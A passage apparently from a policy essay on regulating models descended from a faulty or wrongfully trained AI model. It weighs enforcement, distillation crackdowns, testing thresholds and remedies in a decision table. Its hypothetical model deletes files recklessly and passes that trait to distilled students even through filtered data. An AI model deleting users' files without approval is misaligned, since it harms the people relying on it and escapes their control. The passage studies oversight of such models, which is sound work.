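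Neither approach supports deleting every descendant. A court that follows Munich could order B's developer to remove the memorised passages, and could allow deletion only if that failed. Mukherjee and Chang's lineage rule could still apply to a model that contains no memorised passages, because the rule depends on descent.

### Restrictions that authorities can enforce

Even a proportionate restriction does little if nobody can enforce it. In July 2026, the success of Moonshot's Kimi model revived efforts in Washington to restrict Chinese open-weight models, but officials may be unable to trace such a model after a few rounds of copying and distillation.

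Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this objection as it applies to lawsuits. An order requiring Meta to delete its Llama models would not reach the millions of copies held by other people, because court orders generally bind only the parties to a case. He is unsure whether courts should order deletion anyway. It might achieve little, but exempting developers who publish their weights would reward them for making the harm worse.

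Authorities have more control over companies that host or distribute a model than over private copies of it. Relatively few platforms host most downloadable weights, and they can remove exact copies of a restricted model and lightly modified versions identified by comparing weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped that plan and several others.

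Companies that sell products containing a model are also easy to find, because they have contracts and customers. A regulator can require them to disclose which models they built on, and government agencies can go further by refusing to buy their products. One of Axios's sources described procurement rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure as "slower and more durable" than a ban.

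Politics may limit enforcement as much as technology does. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a panel of US agencies had identified the companies and approved adding them to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

Authorities mostly can't control private copies. How much this matters depends on why A was restricted. If the reason was that A deletes files, the person most at risk from a private copy is usually the one running it, who has good reason to heed a notice. If the reason was that A's developer gained an unfair head start, most of the profit comes from public sales, which authorities can see. Private copies are the biggest problem when A can provide knowledge that helps someone build a weapon, because a person who wants that help will keep the copy and ignore the notice.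 In that case, safeguards have to be in place before the weights are published.

Long chains of distillation are harder to handle because traits can persist for ten generations, while proof of descent may fail after one. Some dangerous descendants will therefore escape any rule based on ancestry, which is a reason to test capable agents whatever their origin. Such a rule should still cover B, whose weights show where it came from. For the models in between, each developer could be required to warn its direct recipients, as Rite Aid was, so that no one has to trace every descendant. The duty needs a penalty, because a single developer that stays silent would keep the warning from everyone further down the chain.

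Governments and AI companies can also make new descendants harder to produce. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic now prevents users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, one way of extracting a model's reasoning. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a wider effort in November 2026 by the US government and American AI companies to stop methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Restricting chips could slow those developers further. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months and expects the gap to grow to at least twelve months if it loses all its overseas computing. These measures delay future models, including harmless ones, but do not affect descendants that people have already downloaded.

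### False restrictions and missed hazards

A regulator often has to act before it knows which descendants are faulty. Suppose 100 companies each trained a student on A's filtered records, as C's developer did, and 30 of the students delete files recklessly. Each faulty student in service does $200,000 of damage a month, and each safe student that the regulator withdraws costs its users $50,000 a month. For simplicity, assume a faulty student's work is worth nothing.

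If the regulator waits for test results and does nothing in the meantime, the damage is $30 \times 200{,}000$, or 6 million dollars a month. If it withdraws all 100, users of the 70 safe students lose 3.5 million dollars a month. Withdrawal is better here, and it stays better as long as the share of faulty models, $p$, is above

$$p = \frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000 + 200{,}000} = 20\%.$$

A lighter restriction does better than either. If requiring approval for deletions costs $5,000 a month per model and prevents 90% of the damage, the total is $1.1 million, with $0.5 million for approvals and $0.6 million for the remaining damage.

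The regulator faces the same trade-off when setting the pass mark for the tests. Suppose that with a moderate pass mark, 5% of faulty students pass and 2% of safe ones fail. On average, 1.5 faulty students stay in service and 1.4 safe ones are lost, which costs $370,000 a month. A stricter pass mark lets through only 1% of faulty students but fails 20% of safe ones. Damage falls to $60,000 a month, but users lose $700,000, so the total cost roughly doubles.

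If each faulty student did $2 million of damage a month, the moderate pass mark would cost about $3.1 million and the strict one $1.3 million. The regulator should therefore set a stricter pass mark for an agent that can access hospital records than for one that tidies a photo collection, even if both descend from A in the same way.

### Decisions for models B to E

The table gives a decision for each model under each of the three grounds. The decisions under the second and third grounds apply when the pirated books or the rival's answers entered A during A's own fine-tuning, so A's base model and M are clean. They also apply when the developers of B to E did not know about the wrong and A made a substantial difference to their models. Royalties go to whoever A's developer wronged and cover use after the developer receives notice.

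A developer that knew of the wrongdoing should face stricter remedies, namely damages and a ban for the length of its head start. Deleting a model is appropriate only if its developer knew of the wrongdoing and most of the model's value comes from it, or if the model does serious, continuing harm that no lighter remedy can stop.

| Model | A behaves unsafely | A's developer trained it on pirated books | A's developer extracted a rival's capabilities |
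|---|---|---|---|
| B (fine-tuned from A) | Require approval for deletions immediately, and withdraw B if it fails the clearance test. B began with the fault, and ordinary fine-tuning may not have removed it. | Retrain from A's base model by a deadline, with a royalty until then. This removes A's contribution at modest cost, though B's developer must find agent skills elsewhere. | Charge a royalty until the head start ends. B began with everything A gained, but its developer took nothing from the rival. |
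| C (filtered outputs, A's base model) | Require approval for deletions until C passes. Filtering did not protect similar students that shared their teacher's base model. | Charge a royalty on the share of C's skill that an ablation attributes to A. Deletion would also destroy the lawful share. | Charge a royalty on the measured gain until the head start ends. Clean safety tests make no difference to this debt. |
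| D (unfiltered outputs, different base model) | Search D's training data for deletions and test D by a deadline. If the search finds any, require approval in the meantime. A different base model protects D only partly. | Treat D like C. Its different starting weights do not change what it gained from A's answers. | Treat D like C, and charge nothing if a control trained without A does as well. |
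| E (30% A, 70% M) | Test E by a deadline, but leave it in service if M is harmless and its weight changes were about as large as A's. Otherwise treat E like B. | Replace E with M, or merge M with a clean model. Removing A requires little or no training. | Charge a royalty only if E outperforms M, because M owes nothing to the rival. |
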